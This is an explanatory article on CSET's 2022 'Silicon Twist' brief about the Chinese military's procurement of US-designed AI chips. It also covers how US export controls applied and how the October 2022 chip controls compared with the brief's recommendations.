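# "Silicon Twist": CSET's 2022 report on the Chinese military's purchases of US-designed AI chips

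## What was the report about, and which export rules applied when it appeared?

*Silicon Twist: Managing the Chinese Military's Access to AI Chips* is a policy brief by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington, published it in June 2022. *Silicon Twist* examines how China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), obtains the processors that train and run machine learning systems, known as AI chips, and what the United States could do about it. Using purchase notices that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020, it identifies orders for 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design, and seven Chinese vendors that supplied them.

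CSET's most important finding for policy was that probably none of the 97 chips would have required an export licence from the United States or any other government. This was despite Washington having prohibited arms sales to China since 1989 and tightened its rules on selling commercial technology to the Chinese military in 2020. The explanation lies partly in how companies make chips and partly in how the rules are worded.

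### Why the PLA wants AI chips

Chinese leaders expect AI to bring about the "intelligentization" of warfare, which CSET describes as ubiquitous sensor networks, machines fighting machines, and faster operations. This is the latest of three overlapping phases in Chinese military planning. Mechanization, a priority from the 1980s, meant adopting armoured vehicles and other modern platforms. Informatization, from the 1990s, meant using precision weapons and networks to win through control of information. Intelligentization entered China's defence white papers in 2015, while some units were still replacing towed guns with self-propelled ones.

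*Silicon Twist* grew out of a longer CSET study of the PLA's AI purchases, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021). For that study, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy started with 66,207 notices dated between 30 March and 1 December 2020, of which 18,354 were public announcements of equipment contracts, ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. They searched for fourteen keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 candidates. They excluded 180, because "learning" also matched military education and "robot" also matched factory tools, which left 343, or 1.9 percent of the public contracts. About a third of the 343 concerned autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, and 63 concerned intelligence and surveillance. Smaller groups covered maintenance, electronic warfare, training, command systems and target recognition.

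Most of these purchases were small. Some 205 notices gave a price, averaging $240,000 and totalling about $49 million. The study's best-known figure, more than $1.6 billion a year spent on AI, is instead based on the defence budget. The PLA spends roughly $86 billion a year on equipment, and the study applies AI's 1.9 percent share of contracts to that sum. This method is shaky because it works only if the average AI contract costs about as much as the average equipment purchase, and the equipment budget also pays for warships. Fedasiuk and colleagues call the figure a minimum, since secret programmes and much research spending lie outside the records. They may well be right that the true figure is higher. An earlier CSET estimate, made by a different method, put a ceiling of about $2.7 billion on Chinese defence AI research in 2018, so the evidence probably supports nothing more precise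 than "low billions".

The contracts studied in *Harnessed Lightning* repeatedly involved computing hardware, though that was not the report's original subject. One unit of the PLA's Strategic Support Force, then its branch for space, cyber and electronic warfare, ordered a multilingual text-processing system from a Nanjing company whose products run on Nvidia processors. Further research found orders for the American chips themselves, placed through intermediary companies. *Silicon Twist* examined those orders.

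The earlier study also shows why it is hard to tell a military customer from a civilian one. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, China's government tries to join the civilian and defence technology sectors so that each can use the other's work. Of the 273 AI suppliers that Fedasiuk and colleagues identified, 166 were private companies, and two-thirds of those had started up since 2010. Only 8 percent of all the suppliers appeared on the US export control and sanctions lists that the authors checked. Some made a business of importing foreign components and reselling them to sanctioned defence companies. (Small private firms were numerous, which does not make them dominant: in a later CSET dataset, eleven of the fifteen organisations at the top of the table were state-owned enterprises or defence-affiliated research institutions.)

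### The chips and who makes them

Machine learning puts two different loads on a processor. Training means developing a model by running enormous numbers of calculations over data, sometimes for weeks. Inference means running the finished model on new inputs, such as a drone's camera feed. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 primer, distinguishes three sorts of hardware for these jobs:

- Graphics processing units (GPUs) carry out many similar calculations at once, and developers mostly use them for training.
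- Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) have circuits that the customer can rewire after manufacture, and they serve mostly for inference.
- Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) have a fixed design for a narrow task, which can be either training or inference.

An ordinary central processor can do the same arithmetic, but inefficiently. CSET estimates that running an AI application on general-purpose or outdated chips can cost tens to thousands of times more than running it on the newest specialised chips. A military that wants advanced AI therefore has a strong reason to seek out the newest specialised chips.

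American companies lead the design of these chips and supply the software that chip designers everywhere use, including Chinese ones. Leading-edge factories have become so expensive that few firms can run them, and Nvidia and Xilinx send their designs to contract manufacturers. Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China's Path to AI Superiority* (2022) named Samsung in South Korea and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) as the main ones when the brief appeared. China had spent heavily to catch up, but chipmaking depends on specialised equipment and on know-how that is hard to acquire from outside. Because the chips are made abroad, an American-designed chip can go from the factory to a Chinese buyer without entering the United States, which is important for export law.

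### The rules in June 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which govern commercial goods with possible military uses. Exporters need a licence from BIS for any export that the regulations would otherwise forbid. Most trade needs no licence, and Saif Khan (2020) calculated in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* that more than 98 percent of US exports to China in 2019 fell outside the controls.

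Some goods need a licence whoever the Chinese buyer is. They appear on the Commerce Control List, which largely follows a list agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 states that includes South Korea. Taiwan cannot join because of its legal status, but it bases its own list on the same text. Other goods need a licence only when the customer is military. Khan's survey gives the position for each kind of AI chip, and it had not changed in substance by the time of *Silicon Twist*:

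| Chip | Licence needed for any buyer in China? | Licence needed for a military buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | No | Probably not |
| FPGA | Yes, for certain types | Yes |
| AI ASIC | Unclear | Yes, above performance thresholds |

The control list has mentioned "neural network integrated circuits" since at least 2003, long before the current generation of AI hardware. Khan thought the phrase probably did not cover modern AI chips.

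The Entity List names organisations to which nobody may send controlled US goods without a licence. BIS can extend the requirement to everything under its jurisdiction, including items on no other list. By late 2020 the list included roughly 180 Chinese entities, and being listed could badly damage a company. The memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua had just built a $6 billion plant when BIS listed it in 2018; engineers from its American equipment suppliers left, and the company halted operations the next year. But the licence requirement applies only to listed organisations, and none of the seven vendors in *Silicon Twist* was listed.

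The military end-user rule was meant to cover the rest. Since 2007, exporters had needed a licence for certain goods intended for military *use* in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) added military *users* from 29 June 2020, citing China's "widespread civil-military integration". These include the armed services, the national police, intelligence organisations, and any person or entity whose activities are meant to support military end uses. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, and had been receiving only two or three a year, probably because exporters expected a refusal.

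This rule applies only if the item is "subject to" the US regulations, the item appears on a list attached to the rule, and the exporter has "knowledge" that it is going to a military user or use. To help exporters with the last condition, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a Military End User List in December 2020, with 57 Chinese companies on it according to a notice that UCLA (2020) sent its researchers. An unlisted buyer could still count as military, but the exporter had to find that out. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added separate requirements for military-intelligence customers.

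GPUs probably did not meet the second condition, though the reason for thinking so is not very solid. The attached list includes a broad class of electronic devices that, read plainly, could include GPUs. However, the chip designer AMD classified its GPUs as "EAR99", the category for goods that are on no control list. Khan's "probably not" is based on that classification.

### One GPU, from California to a military academy

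A Chinese distributor might buy a GPU designed by a California company and made in Taiwan, then resell it to a military academy.

The first export is the GPU's design. Sending technical data abroad can require a licence, as sending a machine can. But technical data for GPUs was not controlled even for China, so the design files could be sent to Taiwan without a licence.

Once the factory has made the chip, it is a foreign product, which US law can still control in two main ways. One is the *de minimis* rule, which applies when US-origin content makes up more than a set share of an item's value. For an uncontrolled chip bound for China, that share is 25 percent. The rule excludes intellectual property once it is part of a physical object, so only physical inputs such as materials count, and they would have to make up more than a quarter of the GPU's value by themselves. Khan gives the example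 of AMD's central processors. AMD sends controlled designs to Taiwan, and the finished chips can go on to China outside US controls, however much of their value comes from American design.

The other way is the foreign direct product rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Consolidates and Clarifies the Foreign-Made Direct Product Rules* explains that it covers foreign goods made directly from certain sensitive US technology or software, or made in a plant that is itself a product of such technology. Taiwanese factories use American machines, but the ordinary version of the rule applied only if the finished item was also on the control list for national security reasons, and a GPU was not. Khan warned that the regulations never define "direct product", which makes it hard to be certain. In 2020, BIS had written a much tougher version that covered chips made with American equipment anywhere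 in the world. In February 2022, Global Compliance News' *United States BIS issues final rule* described its target as Huawei entities, and the academy's distributor is not one of them.

Next the chip goes from Taiwan to the distributor. Taiwan's control list does not include it. The distributor is not on the US Entity List, and a listing would have made less difference than one might expect, because outside the Huawei case it blocked shipments from the United States but did not widen the rules on goods made abroad. The military end-user rule also applies to re-exports from third countries, as the law firm Goodwin (2020) told its clients, but only for covered items, and this chip is not one of them. The seller also has an order from a civilian trading company and may not know who the final customer is.

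The last step, the resale inside China, is the first to involve a military end user, and the rule expressly covers transfers within the country. The rule still does not apply, because the chip is not subject to US regulations and a GPU was probably not on the rule's list anyway. Even a better-drafted rule would have been hard to apply in practice. The distributor knows who is buying, but as a Chinese company selling to a Chinese customer, it has little reason to ask Washington for a licence. The designer and the factory, which might well apply for one if they knew who the buyer was, are the least likely to know.

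The answer depends on the details of the example. If the same GPU were shipped from a warehouse in the United States, US rules would apply, and a distributor on the Entity List would need a licence, while an unlisted one probably would not. If the chip were one of the controlled types of FPGA instead of a GPU, Taiwan's own list would apply. The 97 chips included some FPGAs and ASICs, which is one reason to treat the word "likely" in CSET's conclusion as a real qualification.

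Under the military end-user rule, BIS could also notify a company that a specific product needed a licence because it might be diverted to the military, regardless of what the company knew about its customer. The agency rarely did so. On 26 August 2022, about two months after *Silicon Twist* came out, it sent such a notice to Nvidia, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) reported. The notice covered all future exports to China of the A100 and the forthcoming H100, according to the company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). Until then, Nvidia could sell the A100, its leading data-centre GPU at the time, to an ordinary Chinese customer without a licence. Broader controls on advanced chips followed in October 2022, six weeks after the notice.

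## What did the purchase records show, and how much can they prove?

CSET built its case from procurement records, the notices in which a military buyer asks for goods (a tender) or names the company chosen to supply them (an award). Very few of these notices concern AI chips. Zafar, in *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel’s Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army Warns Report*, an article for the hardware news site Wccftech, gives the number left after each step of the search:

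| Step | Notices left |
|---|---|
| Everything collected | 66,321 |
| Notices for the supply of equipment | 21,088 |
| Matches for keywords such as "GPU", "processor" and "microprocessor" | 323 |
| Notices that name a GPU, FPGA or ASIC | 24 |
| Notices with further details of the order | 11 |

The first two figures nearly match the 66,207 notices and 21,086 equipment awards that Fedasiuk and colleagues counted for *Harnessed Lightning*, so *Silicon Twist* very probably reuses that collection. This also explains why CSET heads its tables "April to November 2020" while Zafar writes of March to December. The collection runs from 30 March to 1 December, which is three days longer than April to November.

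The last row is less clear because Zafar first describes the eleven as the contracts that stated a quantity, and later as contracts that each named a specific product, most of them with a quantity. Either way, 97 is a number of chips, presumably the sum of the quantities buyers stated, so a GPU contract that gave no quantity can have added little or nothing. The orders were small, averaging about four chips per contract across all 24, or nine if the eleven account for the whole total. One was for four Intel processors. Some press accounts misreported the 97 figure. Defense One wrote of 97 purchase records, four times the real number of contracts, and The Epoch Times' *How the Chinese Military is Buying American AI Chips* called the 97 chips "unique", which implies that the PLA had ordered 97 different models.

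"Chinese military" is also a broad term here. CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* explains that official Chinese records treat state-owned defence companies as extensions of the PLA. The PLA's service branches made only 3,726 of the 18,354 public awards in the earlier study. Defence companies, regional commands, military academies and research institutes made the rest. An order from a rocket manufacturer's subsidiary therefore counts as a military purchase. That seems reasonable given what such companies make, but it is broader than most readers of the headlines would assume.

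### American chips and unlisted suppliers

Four American companies designed nearly all of the 97 chips: Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, a smaller firm known for FPGAs used in aerospace. Most of the purchases were of GPUs. CSET also looked for orders of high-end AI chips from the Chinese companies Sugon, Sunway, Hygon, Phytium and Huawei's HiSilicon, and found none.

Chinese AI chips could be absent from these contracts even if the military was buying them. Twenty-four contracts are a small sample, and a military buyer could get Chinese chips inside a complete computer, or from a state institute that never advertises. One of the notices that Fedasiuk and colleagues give as examples is a tender for work on an AI accelerator card, including tests on a platform based on Shenwei, the processor line behind China's Sunway supercomputers. This is not an order for a Chinese AI chip, so it doesn't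 contradict CSET, but it does suggest that at least one buyer was already trying to do AI work on a Chinese processor.

All the contracts for American chips went to seven intermediary suppliers, Chinese companies that win military contracts and obtain the foreign-designed chips for them. The suppliers were based in Beijing, Tianjin, Zhengzhou, Hangzhou and Xi'an. According to The Epoch Times, their customers included the Academy of Military Sciences, the Strategic Support Force and the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of rockets and satellites. None of the seven was on the Military End User List or the Entity List.

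That none of the seven chip suppliers was listed is less striking than it sounds, because only 8 percent of the PLA's 273 AI suppliers in the earlier study were on US control or sanctions lists. If chip suppliers were listed at the same rate, the chance that none of seven would be listed is 0.92 to the seventh power, or about 56 percent. The 8 percent also includes suppliers on Treasury and Defense department lists, so the chance would be higher for the two Commerce Department lists alone. The seven companies illustrate a gap in the lists well, but the evidence for the size of that gap comes from the earlier study's 273 suppliers.

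CSET thought that probably none of the chips needed an export licence. This is least certain for one FPGA in the records, the Xilinx Virtex-7. Only certain types of FPGA were controlled, and the Virtex-7 is a family of parts that differ widely in size and speed. Without the exact part number, nobody can tell whether a given order fell under the controls.

### Two orders from 2020

In April 2020 Sitonholy, a company in Tianjin, won a contract to supply Nvidia Titan V GPUs to the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research institute. Nvidia's website listed Sitonholy as a partner, and Sitonholy advertised itself as an "elite-level partner" and authorised distributor. According to The Epoch Times, its customers also included 80 percent of the Chinese universities working on AI. The US government did not add Sitonholy to the Entity List until 2024.

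CSET acknowledges that American chip companies may not know when their products are bound for the Chinese military. In this sale, only one company stood between Nvidia and the academy, and Nvidia publicly endorsed that company. Nvidia may still not have known about the sale, and it probably had no legal duty to ask, but it could have found out more easily than if the chips had passed through several traders.

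The other case looks more suspicious. In August 2020 a subsidiary of CASC ordered Nvidia TX1 and Xilinx Virtex-7 processors from Beijing Hengsheng Technology, which deals in smart processors and high-performance computing. Public financial records list two contact email addresses for Hengsheng, and dozens of other technology consultancies in Beijing had registered the same two. CSET inferred from this that Hengsheng appeared to be a front company.

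The inference is plausible, and CASC had a motive to use a front. The US Defense Department designates CASC a Chinese military company, so a cautious foreign seller might refuse its order but accept one from an unknown Beijing consultancy. But shared email addresses are weak evidence, because an accountant or registration agent who files paperwork for dozens of small firms could use the same address for all of them. CASC also didn't need a front to get foreign goods. Fedasiuk and colleagues describe another Beijing company, Zhongtian Yonghua, which won a CASC contract for intelligent sensor equipment in the same month. A business directory describes it as an agent for imported instruments, mainly from American and Japanese makers such as Agilent, Fluke and Hioki. Hengsheng may also have been an ordinary import business with a military customer.

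Some later accounts stated the claim more firmly. Zafar kept the hedge, writing that Hengsheng "appears to be" a front. But The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party, reported that the researchers "found" the PLA using front companies, in the plural, and Defense One described the military as "setting up dummy corporations". No one has published evidence that the PLA set up Hengsheng.

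### What could these chips do?

CSET wrote that only cutting-edge chips are suitable for cutting-edge neural networks, and that in 2022 this generally meant chips "at the 12 nm node and below". A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named in nanometres (nm). A smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area and less energy per calculation.

Only one of the three models in the Sitonholy and Hengsheng orders meets CSET's test for cutting-edge chips. The Titan V, released in 2017, is a 12-nanometre chip, the largest size the test allows. The TX1, from 2015, is a 20-nanometre chip, and the Virtex-7, which Xilinx announced in 2010, is a 28-nanometre one. The Hengsheng order, the more suspicious of the two, was therefore for hardware that would not count as cutting-edge under CSET's test.

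None of the orders for these 97 chips gave a buyer the means to train a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known large language model of 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A Titan V can in theory perform about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ of the relevant operations per second, so 97 of them could perform roughly 10¹⁶. Even if all the chips had been Titan Vs and had gone to one buyer, training GPT-3 would have taken about eleven months at full theoretical speed. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third of that speed, which makes it nearly three years. The chips were of several kinds and went to several buyers, so each buyer had less computing power than this estimate assumes.

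But much military AI is far smaller. Fedasiuk and colleagues cite papers by PLA units and defence engineers who recognised targets with more than 80 percent accuracy using SSD300 and YOLO, two programs that find objects in images. A researcher can train either one on a single GPU of the Titan V's class, so a handful of Titan Vs is enough for a laboratory doing that sort of work.

Weak chips can also be useful for running models after training. The TX1 is a small module that does this on board robots, drones and similar machines. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* describes what Chinese engineers hoped to do with the TX2i, a later module in the same family that costs a few hundred dollars and has about one-fiftieth of the computing power of Nvidia's H100. A team from the Beijing Power Machinery Research Institute and Dalian University of Technology judged it well suited to adjusting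 the fuel supply and diagnosing faults in a scramjet, the type of engine that powers some hypersonic weapons. A missile engineer may need a cheap module that fits inside the vehicle and have no use for a data-centre GPU.

CSET's 12-nanometre line is therefore a fair guide to which chips can train advanced models, but a poor guide to military value. The summary documents don't make this distinction clear. CSET's one-page version describes all three kinds of chip as useful for training AI systems, although FPGAs and modules like the TX1 are used mostly for inference.

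### From orders to deliveries

An award notice does not prove that a chip reached a military laboratory. Fedasiuk and colleagues describe awards as equipment that the PLA "sought to acquire and ostensibly received". CSET explains that in competitive bidding, the buyer typically lists two or three candidates and marks the winner "number one", and the notice may give a deadline for other vendors to protest. Awards can also be cancelled. The 2020 collection includes 2,845 notices that modify or annul earlier ones, though some probably concern tenders that never reached an award.

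Zafar reports that CSET acknowledged it could not confirm that the chips were delivered, though it judged the suppliers fully capable of delivering them. The Wire China's *How the PLA has tried to get around chip export controls* draws on an analysis of a larger collection, more than 3,800 tenders from 2019 to 2025, and notes the same limitation.

Other weaknesses in the data make the count too low. The PLA classifies some of its contracts, and CSET could not search those for chips. Zafar puts their number at close to 2,000 for the period, but the table in *Harnessed Lightning* lists 2,513 confidential or secret awards, about 12 percent of the total. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the most expensive AI projects are probably among them. Military censors also replaced parts of some public notices with strings of Xs.

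The count also misses chips inside finished products. Glaucus-Tech, the Nanjing company that won the Strategic Support Force's text-processing order, uses Nvidia's Tesla P40 GPU in its products, but a search for contracts that name a chip would miss such an order. The PLA often buys ready-made AI systems from universities and private companies, which buy American chips themselves. Sitonholy supplied so many universities that the PLA may well have obtained more hardware this way than through direct orders.

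For these reasons, 97 is a minimum for the number of chips the PLA and its defence companies ordered in those eight months, but they may have received fewer. At $10,000 apiece, 97 chips would have been worth less than $1 million. The Epoch Times repeats CSET's estimate that China bought between $2.5 billion and $5 billion worth of AI chips in 2021, and the 97 would be under 0.04 percent of the lower figure. These figures are not enough to work out the military's true share of the market or its total stock of chips.

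CSET makes a stronger claim in the one-page version of its report than in the executive summary. The executive summary offers "a limited but detailed look" and refers to "placing orders". The one-page version, written with Congress and the Commerce Department in mind, says the cases "prove" that the Chinese military uses intermediary suppliers to get American-designed AI chips. It describes the 97 chips as "sold", a word CSET also uses in the full text.

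The evidence falls just short of proving that any of the chips were delivered. The notices establish only that buyers wanted the chips and picked a supplier. But it's hard to believe that all 24 orders fell through, mostly because nothing stood in the way of delivery. The chips were commercial products that probably didn't require a licence, and at least one of the sellers was an authorised distributor.

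CSET also writes that the PLA's progress in AI "largely depends" on continued access to AI chips, and the earlier study describes "wholesale dependence" on American designs. The contracts are much weaker evidence for this broader claim, and two dozen small orders cannot establish it. Figures for China as a whole give better support. For example, Fedasiuk and colleagues quote an estimate by researchers at China's industry ministry that imports supply more than 90 percent of the country's high-end chips. The researchers' paper dates from 2018 and isn't about the military. Their estimate makes the PLA's dependence likely but doesn't show how badly a cut-off would hurt.

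The one-page version adds that the PLA obtains the chips "to support their military modernization", but PLA notices contain very little about what a product is for. The order would have looked the same whether the Academy of Military Sciences wanted its Titan Vs to train a target-recognition network or to draw the graphics for a war game.

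## What did the report recommend, and did the October 2022 controls follow it?

CSET considered four responses to the PLA's purchases: blacklist the suppliers, stop selling AI chips to China altogether, keep the existing rules, or write new controls based on chip characteristics. It recommended the last and wanted allied governments to take part. Less than four months later, BIS introduced controls of this kind. But the United States acted alone, and for the most powerful chips the result was close to the embargo that CSET had opposed.

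### The four options

Adding suppliers to the Entity List one by one would be the smallest change, since BIS already has the power to do it and ordinary trade could continue. A listing can also cripple a company, as Fujian Jinhua's case shows. CSET nonetheless compared this approach to "whack-a-mole". A military buyer who loses one vendor can find another, and investigators struggle to follow chips in transit, which "do not carry an easily observable signature", a phrase Defense One quoted.

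In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a case that supports CSET. He writes that in 2015 the US government stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to the National University of Defense Technology, a military university that builds supercomputers. Direct sales ended, but the university kept getting the chips through shell companies, and its later machines still used the newest Xeons. He adds that a Chinese organisation can change shell companies in days or weeks, much faster than BIS can list them.

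Even if BIS blacklisted every trader, the PLA could still buy finished AI systems from universities and private companies. CSET therefore expected that a policy aimed only at the PLA and the big defence companies "would minimally affect the quality of systems and services" they could buy. This is the stronger of the two objections, because BIS could list traders faster with more staff, but a university's ordinary GPU order would still not count as a military purchase.

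An embargo avoids that problem because nobody has to identify the buyer. CSET rejected it mainly because of the cost. China accounted for about 25 percent of the world's AI chip consumption, or $2.5 billion to $5 billion in 2021, and American designers would lose billions of dollars a year. CSET warned of "severe and potentially catastrophic consequences" for the US industry and its long-term innovation, and doubted that Washington could make up for the lost market. It also thought that persuading the leaders of Taiwan and South Korea, where the chips are made, to go along with an embargo would be "extremely difficult".

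"Catastrophic" looks too strong. Nvidia alone had revenue of about $27 billion in the year to January 2022, so losing even the whole $5 billion would have hurt it badly but not ruined it. The worry about Taipei and Seoul was more reasonable, since US law did not then cover most of the chips that Taiwanese and South Korean factories shipped to China.

CSET took the case for leaving the rules alone more seriously than its press coverage suggests. It wrote that whether the United States should even try to manage the PLA's access was a contentious question with "too many unknown variables to answer confidently". Chip sales pay for American research, and Washington has to weigh that gain against whatever the chips add to Chinese military power. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, had also discussed the security benefits of China's dependence on foreign chips, which lasts only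 while China can keep buying them. But the existing rules struck no real balance between trade and security, because if none of the 97 chips needed a licence, Washington was not weighing these sales at all.

### What CSET wanted instead

"Silicon Twist" proposed controlling chips by their physical and technical characteristics. It recommended that the Commerce Department publish a list of "emerging and foundational technologies", which Congress had required in 2018, and include high-end chips and other computing resources. It also recommended that Taiwan and South Korea adopt matching controls. Ryan Fedasiuk, the lead author, expected both to be willing, and in a FedScoop interview carried by CSET called the idea "a commonsense solution" that Taiwan's government would probably "jump at".

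CSET's proposal was not entirely consistent. Its executive summary describes controls based on a chip's features "rather than on their intended applications or end-users". But CSET also wanted Commerce to identify the chips useful for training AI and then work with partner governments to "screen intended end-users" before export. Under that version, a seller would need a licence because of the chip's performance, but whether it got one would depend on who the customer was. Governments would still have to tell military customers from civilian ones, which CSET had just argued was very hard. A government that accepts CSET's account of the problem could reasonably conclude that it should refuse every application.

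The report's other recommendation was to spend more on open-source intelligence, the study of published material such as the procurement records it used. Fedasiuk called the PLA's access to chips "a resource problem" and wanted more Chinese-speaking analysts who were not subject to the laws that govern military and intelligence agencies. This would help under any of the four options, because officials need names to put on a blacklist, and licensing officers need them to judge an unknown Beijing consultancy.

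FedScoop asked Fedasiuk whether controls might defeat their own purpose in the long run by pushing China to build up its own chip industry. Fedasiuk replied that China was already investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and that its effort seemed "dialed up to 11" on a scale of 1 to 10.

That answers a worry about subsidies, but controls could also give Chinese chip designers more customers. Critics of the first restrictions on Nvidia, whose argument Allen sets out, pointed out that these designers could not compete with Nvidia because they had too few customers to improve their products and bring down costs. If Nvidia had to leave China, its customers there would go to Chinese firms, even if subsidies were already at their maximum. Allen agreed and argued that chip controls make sense only if the United States also stops China from making equivalent chips. The October rule tried to do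 that by controlling chipmaking equipment, while CSET's main recommendations concerned only chips and computing.

### What the October rule says

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the legal text of the October 2022 controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October. The parts on advanced chips took effect two weeks later and added a new category to the Commerce Control List for chips that meet two thresholds.

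The first threshold is for computing performance. The exporter multiplies the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The chip reaches the threshold if the result is 4,800 or more. Multiplying by bit length makes different chips comparable, since many processors handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

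To meet the second threshold, a chip must be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, counting both directions but not traffic with its working memory. Developers train large models on many chips at once, which constantly share results, so a fast link marks a chip as suitable for a data centre. Allen explains that this condition left China free to buy powerful chips meant for single machines, such as games consoles.

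A seller needs a licence to send a chip that reaches both thresholds to anyone in China, even an American company running a data centre there. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so Allen calls the requirement a ban in practice.

Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, so BIS also wrote a new foreign direct product rule for them. A chip made abroad now falls under US law if it meets three conditions:

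- It is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is.
- It reaches the two thresholds.
- The seller knows that it is going to China, or into a product bound for China.

According to Allen, every advanced chip factory in the world depends critically on American technology, so the first condition is nearly always met.

Under the October 2022 controls, if the California company's GPU is powerful enough, its shipment from the Taiwanese factory to the Chinese distributor now needs a US licence, and so does the distributor's resale to the military academy. The company no longer has to find out who the final customer is, because a GPU that powerful needs a licence for any buyer in China.

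### Two chips under the formula

The Titan V, which Sitonholy contracted to supply to the Academy of Military Sciences, falls well short of both thresholds. Nvidia rates it at 110 trillion operations per second, which at 16 bits gives a score of 110 × 16 = 1,760. The rule uses the bit length of an operation's longest input or output. Because the Titan V can multiply 16-bit numbers and return a 32-bit result, a strict reader might double the score to 3,520, which is still below 4,800.

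The Titan V's transfer rate is lower still. The hardware seller IT Creations lists it without NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. It has only a standard PCI Express connection, which runs at 32 gigabytes per second according to NVIDIA's *Tesla Volta V100 Datasheet*. (The Titan V's specifications do include a figure of 652.8 gigabytes per second, but that is traffic with its memory, which the rule leaves out.)

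Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for calculations that skip zeros, but the higher figure does not count under the rule. The chip's NVLink connection carries 600 gigabytes per second.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second, 16-bit | Performance score | Transfer rate, GB per second | Licence needed for any buyer in China? |
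|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Threshold* | | *4,800* | *600* | |
| Titan V | 110 | 1,760 | 32 | No |
| V100, version with NVLink | 125 | 2,000 | 300 | No |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |

The A100 exceeds the first threshold by 4 percent and meets the second exactly. BIS very probably set the thresholds to cover this chip, which it had already named in its August letter to Nvidia. The close fit also made the rule easy to avoid, since slowing a chip's link was enough to exempt it. Within weeks, Nvidia did this with the A800, a version of the A100 with a 400-gigabyte-per-second link. BIS later revised the thresholds, partly because large numbers of weaker chips can also provide a great deal of computing power, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains.

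### Would the rule have stopped the 2020 purchases?

The October 2022 controls would probably have covered hardly any of the 97 chips in the report. The Titan V, the most advanced of the three models in the Sitonholy and Hengsheng orders, falls below the thresholds, and the TX1 and Virtex-7 fall even further below them. The other contracts probably included few chips that reached the thresholds, because the V100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip until 2020, falls below both, and the A100 came out only in May of that year.

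Some less prominent parts of the rule do apply to weaker chips. BIS extended its control over foreign-made goods to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology and one CASC research institute. Their listings now cover many chips made in Taiwan. But the 28 do not include the Academy of Military Sciences, Sitonholy or Hengsheng.

BIS also restricted less powerful chips when the seller knows they are for a supercomputer. It defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion calculations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within a set volume. A buyer would need about 14,500 Titan Vs to reach the 32-bit threshold.

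The change most relevant to the 2020 orders is a new entry for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second. BIS placed it in the broad class of electronic devices that the military end-user rule already covered. The rule had probably not applied to GPUs before because, as CSET wrote, they were "not a controlled commodity". The Titan V's performance is more than thirteen times the new threshold, so shipping one from the United States to a known military buyer would now require a licence. CSET had suggested much the same thing, extending the military end-user rules to chips that were otherwise uncontrolled. However, the new foreign direct product rule for advanced chips does not cover a chip as weak as the Titan V, so sending one from Taiwan to a civilian distributor would still have required no US licence.

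The October rule restricts hardware for large data centres, so it addresses a different danger from the one in the contracts CSET studied, which show laboratories buying a few chips at a time. Analysts quoted by the South China Morning Post that month expected no immediate effect on the Chinese military. Allen expected the effect to grow because the administration intended to keep the thresholds fixed while chips elsewhere got faster.

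### How closely the rule matches the advice

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed CSET's main technical recommendation by making a chip's measured performance the test. It did not follow the advice to act with allies. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) says the department "briefed and consulted with close allies and partners", which is much less than having them adopt the same rule. BIS calls the new control "unilateral" and promises to replace it if an international export control group adopts an equivalent.

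CSET had written that controls of this kind "would require buy-in from U.S. allies and partners to be effective", which was probably too pessimistic about the chips themselves. The foreign direct product rule puts the obligation on companies, and a factory that ignores it risks losing its American equipment. Taiwan's government signalled on 8 October, the day after the announcement, that Taiwanese companies would comply. CSET's point holds better for chipmaking machines, because other countries make some of the most important ones. Washington needed the Dutch government's agreement on those, and got it in March 2023.

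BIS imposed something close to the embargo that CSET opposed, but only on the A100 and faster chips. The rule left most models on sale, whereas CSET had estimated the cost of losing all AI chip sales to China. Allen describes the restricted chips as a small share of overall demand, but they were expensive. In its August filing, Nvidia said about $400 million of one quarter's sales was at risk. Over a year that would be $1.6 billion, or between a third and two-thirds of CSET's estimate for the whole Chinese market in 2021.

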